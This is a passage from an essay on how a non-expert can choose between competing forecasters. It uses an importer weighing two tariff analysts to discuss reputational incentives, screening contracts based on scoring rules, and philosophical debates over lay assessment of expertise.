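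Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly see it. A field may exclude people with certain viewpoints and so miss evidence they would have noticed. Its members may also exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they need funding. Trade analysts, for example, can sell more advice when importers are nervous. If that leads all of them to overstate the risk of tariffs, the owner won't discover it by comparing Ana with Ben or by asking ten other analysts. Critics from a neighbouring field may point it out, but they often compete for the same money, and she would struggle to judge whether they are right.

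### Newcomers who want to look clever

Newcomers have a particular incentive to seem able, because nobody knows yet whether they are. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who decides over time how much to invest in a project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she overreacts to her private information, and later she becomes too reluctant to change her mind.

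Valsecchi (2018) explains in *Learning from Experts* that the manager in the model gets an imperfect private reading of the project's prospects in each period. Able managers get more precise readings, but observers see only how much each manager invests.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose everyone expects the tariff rate to end up at about 30%, give or take 10 points, and each analyst gets a new reading of the final rate every month. An able analyst's readings are typically off by 10 points, and a weaker analyst's by 20. If both revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, these are the typical sizes of their revisions, in percentage points:

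| Month | Able analyst | Weaker analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

In the first month, an able analyst departs further from what everyone expects than a less able one does, because she has more reason to trust her reading. A large first departure therefore suggests ability, so every analyst is tempted to exaggerate. From the third month on, the able analyst changes her view less, because her earlier readings have already told her most of what she needs to know. Someone who wants to look able will then stick to her view even when the news should change it.

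If this describes Ana, she may believe 62% but say 70% to impress the owner, and she may have refused to lower it in March for the same reason. A newcomer's bold claim is then weaker evidence than it looks, and the owner doesn't know how much to discount it.

Other models that Valsecchi surveys predict that newcomers will be timid. In one by Scharfstein and Stein, able analysts all see the same thing, so a disagreement between two analysts suggests that at least one of them isn't able. The second to speak may then ignore his own information and copy the first, because if they are both wrong, they share the blame. But Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, people move away from the common expectation, because they would share the prize with fewer people if they were right. So an owner who celebrates the most spectacular correct call encourages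 exaggeration, while punishing people for being wrong alone encourages copying.

### What young forecasters do

Stock analysts seem to behave more like the second kind of model. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were less likely to publish early. They had good reason to, because brokerages were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold ones, even when the bold forecasts were just as accurate. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts with more experience and better past accuracy were more likely to make bold forecasts.

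In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) similarly found that economists in one survey who forecast the whole economy became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he used two decades of year-end forecasts from *Business Week* and believes forecasters earn their pay by improving their firm's image or bringing in clients.

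But *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, contradicts Lamont's results using data from the bank's own survey. *Business Week* named its forecasters, whereas the bank keeps its forecasters anonymous, so one possible explanation is that people distort their forecasts less when they have no reputation to gain.

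Newcomers to the anonymous survey don't seem to exaggerate how much they know. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, compared their forecasts of American economic growth and inflation with those of regular participants from 1991 to 2014. First-time forecasters' single best guesses were about as accurate, although their inflation forecasts looked worse when he assumed that newcomers take several surveys to learn. Participants also give probabilities for a range of outcomes, and newcomers spread theirs more widely at three of the four forecast horizons, expressing less certainty than the regulars. Only one or two people joined each quarter, and some may have forecast elsewhere for years.

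Employers don't always punish boldness, either. Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon (2020), in *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?*, followed over a hundred named forecasters of American inflation. Those with poor recent forecasts were more likely to drop out of the data, but bold forecasters were not significantly more likely to drop out. The data don't show whether those who left had lost their jobs, retired or been promoted.

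When a young analyst risks her job by departing from the consensus, she probably believes what she says, though she may be wrong. Agreeing with the consensus is safe, so Ben's agreement with other analysts is weak evidence of what he thinks. But most of the evidence for this comes from jobs where everyone can see the consensus. Ana has less to fear from a striking number, and perhaps more to gain, because she is writing a private memo for someone who has never compared trade forecasts.

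### Making ignorance expensive

The owner can also offer a contract that makes it costly to claim knowledge without having it, so that an informed adviser would accept and an ignorant one would refuse. She would then learn something from the adviser's decision in January, without waiting to see whether there is a tariff in June.

Suppose the adviser states a probability and, once the outcome is known, the owner pays her 0.25 minus the squared error (the Brier score), less a fee of 0.05. One unit might be $1,000. If she believes the chance is p and says so, she expects a squared error of p × (1 − p). If she says q instead, she expects a squared error that is larger by (p − q)², so she expects to earn the most by stating p.

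| What the adviser believes | Expected squared error | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | +0.11 |

Suppose an adviser is offered a bet that pays 0.20 minus the squared error of his forecast. If he is ignorant and says 50%, his squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so he is certain to lose 0.05. He will refuse the bet if he knows he is ignorant. An adviser who rightly believes an event is 90% likely expects to gain 0.11 and will accept.

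However, someone who correctly puts the probability at 60% expects to lose 0.04, so she also refuses, even though she knows something useful. Only people whose probability is above about 72% or below about 28% will accept. Ana at 70% and Ben at 40% would both refuse, so the owner would learn nothing about which of them is better.

She can partly fix this by offering the same terms for twenty questions that she will choose later. Suppose someone expects to give probabilities of 90% or 10% on half of them and to have no idea about the rest. That person expects to gain an average of 0.5 × 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.03 per question, and accepts. Someone whose probabilities always stay between 40% and 60% still refuses.

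### Who else accepts

Suppose another adviser is 90% confident in his answers but right only 60% of the time. He accepts because he expects to gain 0.11 per question, but he loses 0.13 on average. In Gervais, Heaton and Odean's model of managers' pay, very overconfident managers similarly accept contracts that expose them to excessive risk.

Accepting the contract therefore shows only that an applicant is confident. If three of ten applicants know the subject and two others wrongly think they do, all five may accept. Choosing among those five would raise the owner's chance of picking a knowledgeable applicant from 30% to 60%. Raising the stakes won't separate the two groups, because the overconfident applicants also expect to win more. The contract does remove people who only pretend to be sure, whom the owner can't identify by how confident they sound.

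A bet between Ana and Ben has the same weakness. Suppose Ana pays Ben $55 for a promise of $100 if there is a tariff. Ana puts the chance of a tariff at 70%, so she expects to gain $15. Ben puts it at 40%, so he expects to pay out $40 and also gain $15. Both should accept, and if they do, the owner learns only that they believe their own estimates. If Ben declines, he may not believe his 40%, or he may have taken Ana's eagerness to bet as a sign that she knows something he doesn't.

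Money can also distort the choice. Under the owner's contract, someone who says 90% and turns out to be wrong owes her $610. The consultant can afford that, but Ana, a year out of university, may refuse a good bet because she couldn't pay her rent if she lost. A bluffer may accept a bet with an expected loss of $50 if doing so helps him get a job worth $60,000 a year. The contract works best when the adviser gains nothing from accepting except the payments in it.

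### Why a perfect contract is impossible

The owner might look for a better formula, one that every knowledgeable adviser accepts and every ignorant one refuses. Economists have studied this problem since it became clear that some tests are easy for a forecaster to pass. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass a test of calibration. He does this by adjusting his forecasts to the results so far and choosing partly at random, so that no sequence of events can reliably make him fail.

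*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a general result by Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni. If an informed forecaster can pass a test based only on his actual forecasts and the outcomes, an uninformed one can pass it too, even with unlimited data. Track records are still useful, because two forecasters who both pass a calibration test can have very different Brier scores.

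Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result about contracts in 2007, and the owner's terms show why. A knowledgeable adviser may have studied the question and concluded that the chance is 50%, and she will accept only if the owner drops the 0.05 fee. But then an ignorant adviser can say 50% and lose nothing. Changing the formula doesn't help, because some real expert might have good reasons to believe whatever the ignorant adviser happens to believe. A contract that every real expert would accept is one the ignorant adviser would accept too.

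One way round this is to rule out some of the expert's possible answers. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) reports that Moshe Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2011 that screening can work when the ignorant adviser's average belief is one that no informed adviser could hold. Suppose the minister has already decided, and anyone with good contacts in the ministry knows whether the chance of a tariff is 10% or 90%. They expect to gain 0.11 and accept the owner's terms. An ignorant adviser who thinks both are equally likely can only say 50%, and he refuses. This works for questions that somebody can already more or less answer, but not for a forecast in which the best-informed person might honestly say 50%.

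Barreras and Riascos instead set two experts against each other. Each receives the rival's squared error minus his own, plus a small bonus. If the true chance is 70% and Ana knows it, she expects to gain from any rival who gives a different number, and she collects the bonus even if he gives the same one. Suppose Ben doesn't know whether the chance is 40% or 70%. His safest forecast is 55%, and if Ana knows the truth, he expects to lose 0.15², or 0.0225, before the bonus. A bonus of 0.01 is less than that loss, so he should refuse if he wants to be safe in the worst case.

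The theorem assumes that an uninformed expert always judges by the worst case. But if Ben firmly believes the probability is 40%, he expects to win and accepts, however little he knows. Two ignorant advisers can also agree to give the same forecast, and both collect the bonus.

### Paying someone who knows where to look

These results mostly treat an expert as someone who already knows the right probability. A newcomer may know little about a question when she first gets it but be good at researching it. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a contract can sometimes identify such people, if the adviser has to accept it before doing the research.

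Their contract pays the adviser a fixed sum, but she must name the outcome she considers least likely and pay a penalty if it happens. Suppose the sum is $45, the penalty is $100, and the chance of a tariff is 75% if the government is serious and 25% if it is bluffing. An ignorant adviser who thinks the government is equally likely to be serious or bluffing has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $5 on average and refuses the contract.

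Ana may also start out thinking that both are equally likely, but she knows which customs officials to call. Suppose their information points to the right answer three times out of four. If it suggests that the government is serious, the chance of a tariff is 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25%, or 62.5%, so she names "no tariff" and pays the penalty 37.5% of the time. Her chance of paying is the same if it suggests the opposite. She expects to gain $7.50 and should accept if the calls cost her less than that. If they cost more, the owner can multiply both the sum and the penalty by ten, which raises her expected gain to $75 without raising the cost of the calls.

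In this example every adviser with Ana's contacts accepts, including those who start with the same beliefs as the ignorant adviser who refuses. For this to work, the owner needs a rough idea of how much research can help and what it costs, and the advisers must not mind risk. She also has to make her offer before they start work. If she waits until Ana and Ben have each spent a week on the question, she will learn only who has formed a strong opinion, as with the earlier contracts.

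Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that no contract acceptable to all the real experts can deter every ignorant adviser. If last year's bluff alone convinces Ben that the government is bluffing again, he expects to pay the $100 only a quarter of the time, so he will accept the $45 as readily as Ana does, without calling anyone.

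## If reading the signs takes expertise, can an outsider choose well at all?

The owner has to interpret the signs described so far before she can use them. For example, she has to judge whether Ana's department is strict and whether Ben's supporters think for themselves. If that takes knowledge of trade politics, she is no better off than when she started.

### Only a doctor can test a doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge. A temperate person would know what he and others know and don't know. Socrates agrees that this would be very useful, because a city could then give every task to someone who understood it.

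Socrates asks how someone with only a general knowledge of knowledge would test a doctor. The tester would have to judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the doctor treats them correctly, which requires knowing medicine. He might notice that the doctor knows something, but only another doctor could tell whether it was medicine.

Socrates is attacking a definition here and doesn't discuss what patients should do. His argument also assumes that we have to judge a doctor's words and treatments directly. Goldman answers that we can wait and see who recovers, but a newcomer hasn't treated anybody yet.

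Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, agrees that a patient would generally have to know what doctors know to find out whether her doctor is incompetent. She might spot a few quacks by asking the right questions, but only the obvious ones. She can ask her doctor to recommend a cardiologist, but then she is relying on her doctor.

Hardwig still thinks a patient should believe her doctor, because her own amateur research would be less reliable. Experts depend on each other in the same way. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

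Hardwig concedes that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding between them. He says she should suspend judgement or, if she can't, choose on a basis he admits isn't rational. In a 1991 paper he called this kind of trust blind. The owner can't suspend judgement, because by June she will either have filled the warehouse or not.

### Why the signs may fail when they matter most

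Levy agrees with Goldman about which signs matter, and thinks most people already use them. But he argues that when experts really conflict, using the signs well takes expertise that laypeople lack. He thinks a debate, for example, mostly shows who is better prepared, and he has a similar complaint about each of the other signs.

People who reject a scientific consensus often admit that it exists but attribute it to groupthink. The layperson then has to judge whether the scientists depend on each other too much. Some dependence is healthy. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount varies even between branches of one discipline, and Levy thinks only people who know the field can judge it. Citation counts are also hard for a layperson to interpret, because researchers may ignore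 a dissenter for having weak evidence or for being an outsider.

Credentials don't settle lasting disputes either, because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with campaigners who spread doubt about climate science. An outsider could ask someone who is good at judging experts, but would first need a way to recognise that person.

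Each side in the climate dispute accuses the other of being motivated by money, and many scientists do depend on grants for their salaries. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy argues that it takes expertise to see why this money was corrupting and government grants weren't.

Even a track record can mislead. A driver whose new brake pads work well knows that her mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. She could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but her friends may drive differently. In larger disputes, experts can't agree on what happened. Some researchers have attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, while others find that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions. Economists and epidemiologists who disagree about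 the harm done by COVID lockdowns therefore can't just look up who was right.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts settle a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence themselves. Such judgements are usually much less reliable than those of the field's own experts. Levy argues that a layperson who picks a side in a lasting dispute does the same thing with less training. Once she realises this, she has a reason to doubt her conclusion.

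Levy thinks the signs only extend trust that people already have. People who trust the leading universities will trust the experts those universities certify, while people who trust a rival set of institutions will trust that set's experts, and may check credentials and funding just as carefully. So the signs help only those who already trust the right sources. He thinks philosophers should stop looking for better advice to give laypeople, and that societies should instead make reliable sources easier to recognise, as trade associations did for honest sellers once buyers no longer knew them personally.

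### What an ordinary person can find out

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic, arguing that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. Such a person can rank a speaker's expertise on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field, look for signs of dishonesty, and check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

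She tried this on climate change, starting from the Wikipedia article that came up first in a web search. Its links led to a survey of published research in which 75% of the papers accepted human-caused warming or took it for granted. The other 25% dealt with methods or with the distant past, and no paper rejected human-caused warming.

Anderson also thinks laypeople can notice when someone isn't responding to arguments. In her example, a man says there are no transitional fossils between species, and a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The man simply repeats his claim, and anyone can see that this is no answer. But this test can miss someone who invents a reply. Anderson concedes that laypeople couldn't have faulted the man in this way if he had falsely said that two of the animals were reptiles.

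Grundmann describes a case where a quick search would have helped. On a German talk show in 2019, the chest specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann disagreed about whether nitrogen oxides from traffic are harmful at around the legal limit. Köhler had argued that if they were, smokers would die within months, because they inhale vastly more. He was quick-witted, while Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and studies, and viewers were left confused. Both men were professors, but viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann did research on these gases and that Köhler ran a hospital and had never studied them. Most scientists in the field also agreed with Wichmann.

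A viewer could have found this out without knowing any toxicology, but she would have had to trust the scientific community, as Grundmann himself says. He thinks laypeople should start by trusting that community to select competent people, and stop if they learn that it is breaking its own rules. This is close to what Levy means by extending trust, though Grundmann is more confident that laypeople can tell when science is working properly.

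The philosopher Johnny Brennan argued in 2020 that Anderson's criteria are harder to use than she thinks, and that people with wrong opinions need them most but are the least likely to apply them correctly. He suggests that laypeople should also assess themselves as they assess experts. The owner could ask herself which forecast she is hoping for, and whether she would find Ana's memo as convincing if Ben had written it. Self-assessment can't give her knowledge she doesn't have. Brennan treats the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are changing the climate, as an outsider to climate science. Levy replies that climate science relies heavily on physics, so even deciding who is an outsider takes expertise.

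None of this helps the owner much in choosing between Ana and Ben. They are on the same rung of Anderson's ladder, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts agree.

### A sign can work even if nobody can say why

A sign might fail to pick out the better expert, or it might work without the layperson being able to know that it does. The experiment with picture descriptions bears on the first possibility. Readers who knew little about a subject could still often tell which writer knew more, so Socrates was wrong if he meant that people without expertise can't do better than chance. But hardly anyone in that experiment was trying to fool the readers.

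Levy's examples are mostly disputes that have lasted for years. He remarks that if track records could settle these disputes, people would already have used track records to do so. That is probably true, but it also means his examples are cases where the signs have already failed.

Suppose an expert and a pretender disagree in each of 100 cases. In 80 of them the pretender has no training or an obvious financial interest, and people soon stop listening to him. In the other 20 the two look equally good, so a layperson can only guess. A layperson who uses these signs will pick the expert about 90 times out of 100, but someone who studies only the disputes that last will see just the 20 hard cases and think the signs are useless.

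Ana and Ben are new, so nobody has checked the facts in their memos or given them a reasoning test. The owner doesn't know yet whether theirs is one of the easy cases. If she makes every check she easily can and they still look the same, theirs is one of the hard cases, and Levy's pessimism is justified.

She can also avoid some of the problem by using signs that researchers have compared with outcomes, such as the short lottery puzzles. She doesn't need to understand why they predict good forecasting. Levy could say that she is still extending her trust, since she has to trust the researchers. But their claim depends on events that anyone could observe, like a change in food prices. She could repeat the test on her own staff with questions about next month's shipping delays.

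It is harder to justify assuming that a sign that worked for other people and questions will also work for Ana and Ben on tariffs. Some signs, such as hedging, haven't carried over well from one kind of forecast to another.

Suppose a sign picked the better person 65% of the time where researchers tested it. The owner thinks there is a 70% chance that it works as well for tariffs, a 20% chance that it is useless there, and a 10% chance that it is misleading and picks the better person only 35% of the time. Her chance of picking the better analyst is then 0.7 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 35%, or 59%. Her doubt about whether the sign carries over lowers her chance by about six points. If she thought the sign as likely to mislead her as to help, it would be no better than a coin toss. She might well think that if someone with money at stake had worked to produce the sign.

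Some signs are supported by an argument that applies in any field. *The Humility Heuristic* defends the rule that "people worth trusting admit to what they don't know". Suppose honest advisers say "I don't know" to 30% of hard questions and bluffers to 5%. If an adviser confidently answers five hard questions in a row, the chance that he is honest drops from 50% to 18%. The rule helps the owner avoid bluffers but not choose between two honest analysts, and a bluffer who knows the rule can admit ignorance about something unimportant.

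### Checking a few claims closely

Socrates accepts that a craftsman can recognise another craftsman in his own trade. The owner isn't a trade analyst, but after thirty years of importing she knows some of what one should know, such as how customs treats goods that are already at sea when a tariff takes effect. If Ben gets this wrong, she can tell without help.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that people with relevant skills and evidence can justifiably judge matters outside their field more often than most philosophers think, as long as they also know how and to whom to defer. So the owner can judge the analysts on customs practice, but she shouldn't mark either of them down for disagreeing with her about how ministers bargain.

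For most other claims, the owner should look up the answer instead of relying on her own opinion. Grundmann points out that checking an expert's statements against your own beliefs works only if you are an expert yourself. If the owner is often wrong about trade politics, she will agree with a good analyst barely more often than with one who guesses.

An outsider should check claims that an ignorant person would probably get wrong. If 90% of good analysts and 80% of bad ones know when the last tariff began, a correct date barely raises the odds that an analyst is good. If 90% of good analysts but only 30% of bad ones know which goods it exempted, a correct answer triples those odds.

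The owner can use the claims she can check to estimate how far to trust the ones she can't. Suppose Ana's memo contains twelve claims that the owner can look up, and her forecast depends on eight others that the owner can't check. All twelve turn out to be right. If the owner started with no idea how often Ana makes mistakes, a standard rule gives a 13/14 chance that the next claim is right. If it is, the chance for the one after it is 14/15, and so on. Multiplying the first eight of these fractions gives 13/21, or a 62% chance that all eight claims are right. If one of the twelve had been wrong, the chance would be 37%.

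So even after a perfect result, there is more than a one-in-three chance that something Ana relies on is false. That matters a lot if every step of her argument has to hold, but much less if she has several separate reasons and could do without one or two of them.

### Looking at the method

People on internet forums have suggested ways to judge an expert's method when there is no record of results. Some call this "clear box" assessment, because the assessor looks at how the expert reaches her answers instead of counting how many were right. One checklist asks whether someone works with relevant information, does something with it that a beginner wouldn't, gets feedback on the results, and has done all this for long enough. Its author considers these criteria necessary for expertise but not sufficient, so the list is better for ruling people out than for choosing between those who pass.

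One of the checklist's invented examples compares two technology forecasters. The first has a feel for the subject after twenty years and mentions several successes. The second looks for reasons why her forecasts might be wrong, compares them with other people's and spends about a week on each mistake. The second does better on the checklist. That seems sensible, but anyone can describe such a routine in an interview, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters weren't reliable judges of their own methods. So the owner should ask to see Ana's notes on a forecast that went wrong. A newcomer may have some from university, even if nobody scored her forecasts.

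Outsiders can probably judge what feedback an expert gets more easily than the other signs on the list, because it depends largely on the field. A piano teacher can hear within weeks whether a pupil is improving. Tariff threats are usually carried out or dropped within months, so an analyst who follows them at least has a chance to learn. But nobody forecasting the climate of 2100 will find out how they did in time to learn from it. In a story on one forum, the Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang wanted to live forever and recruited advisers to find out how, but they couldn't tell which alchemists to believe. Better advisers wouldn't have helped, since no alchemist knew how to make anyone immortal.

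### When the checks mislead

The claims that are easiest to check are often the least important. A car owner, for example, can tell more easily that new brake pads work than that the car needed them. Twelve correct figures copied from the same official table count more like one successful check than twelve.

Checks can also make a good analyst look bad. Someone who writes quickly may get a date wrong that has no bearing on the forecast, while a duller colleague makes no mistakes because he only repeats the official summary. When the owner finds a mistake, she should ask Ana whether it changes the forecast. Ana may show that it doesn't, or she may lower her 70%. If she sees the official notice and still insists that her date was right, the owner learns more from that than from the mistake.

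Some disputes are about the records themselves. The owner can look up when a tariff took effect because nobody contests the official notice. But some climate sceptics say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record, so a layperson checking a claim about warming first has to decide whose figures to believe.
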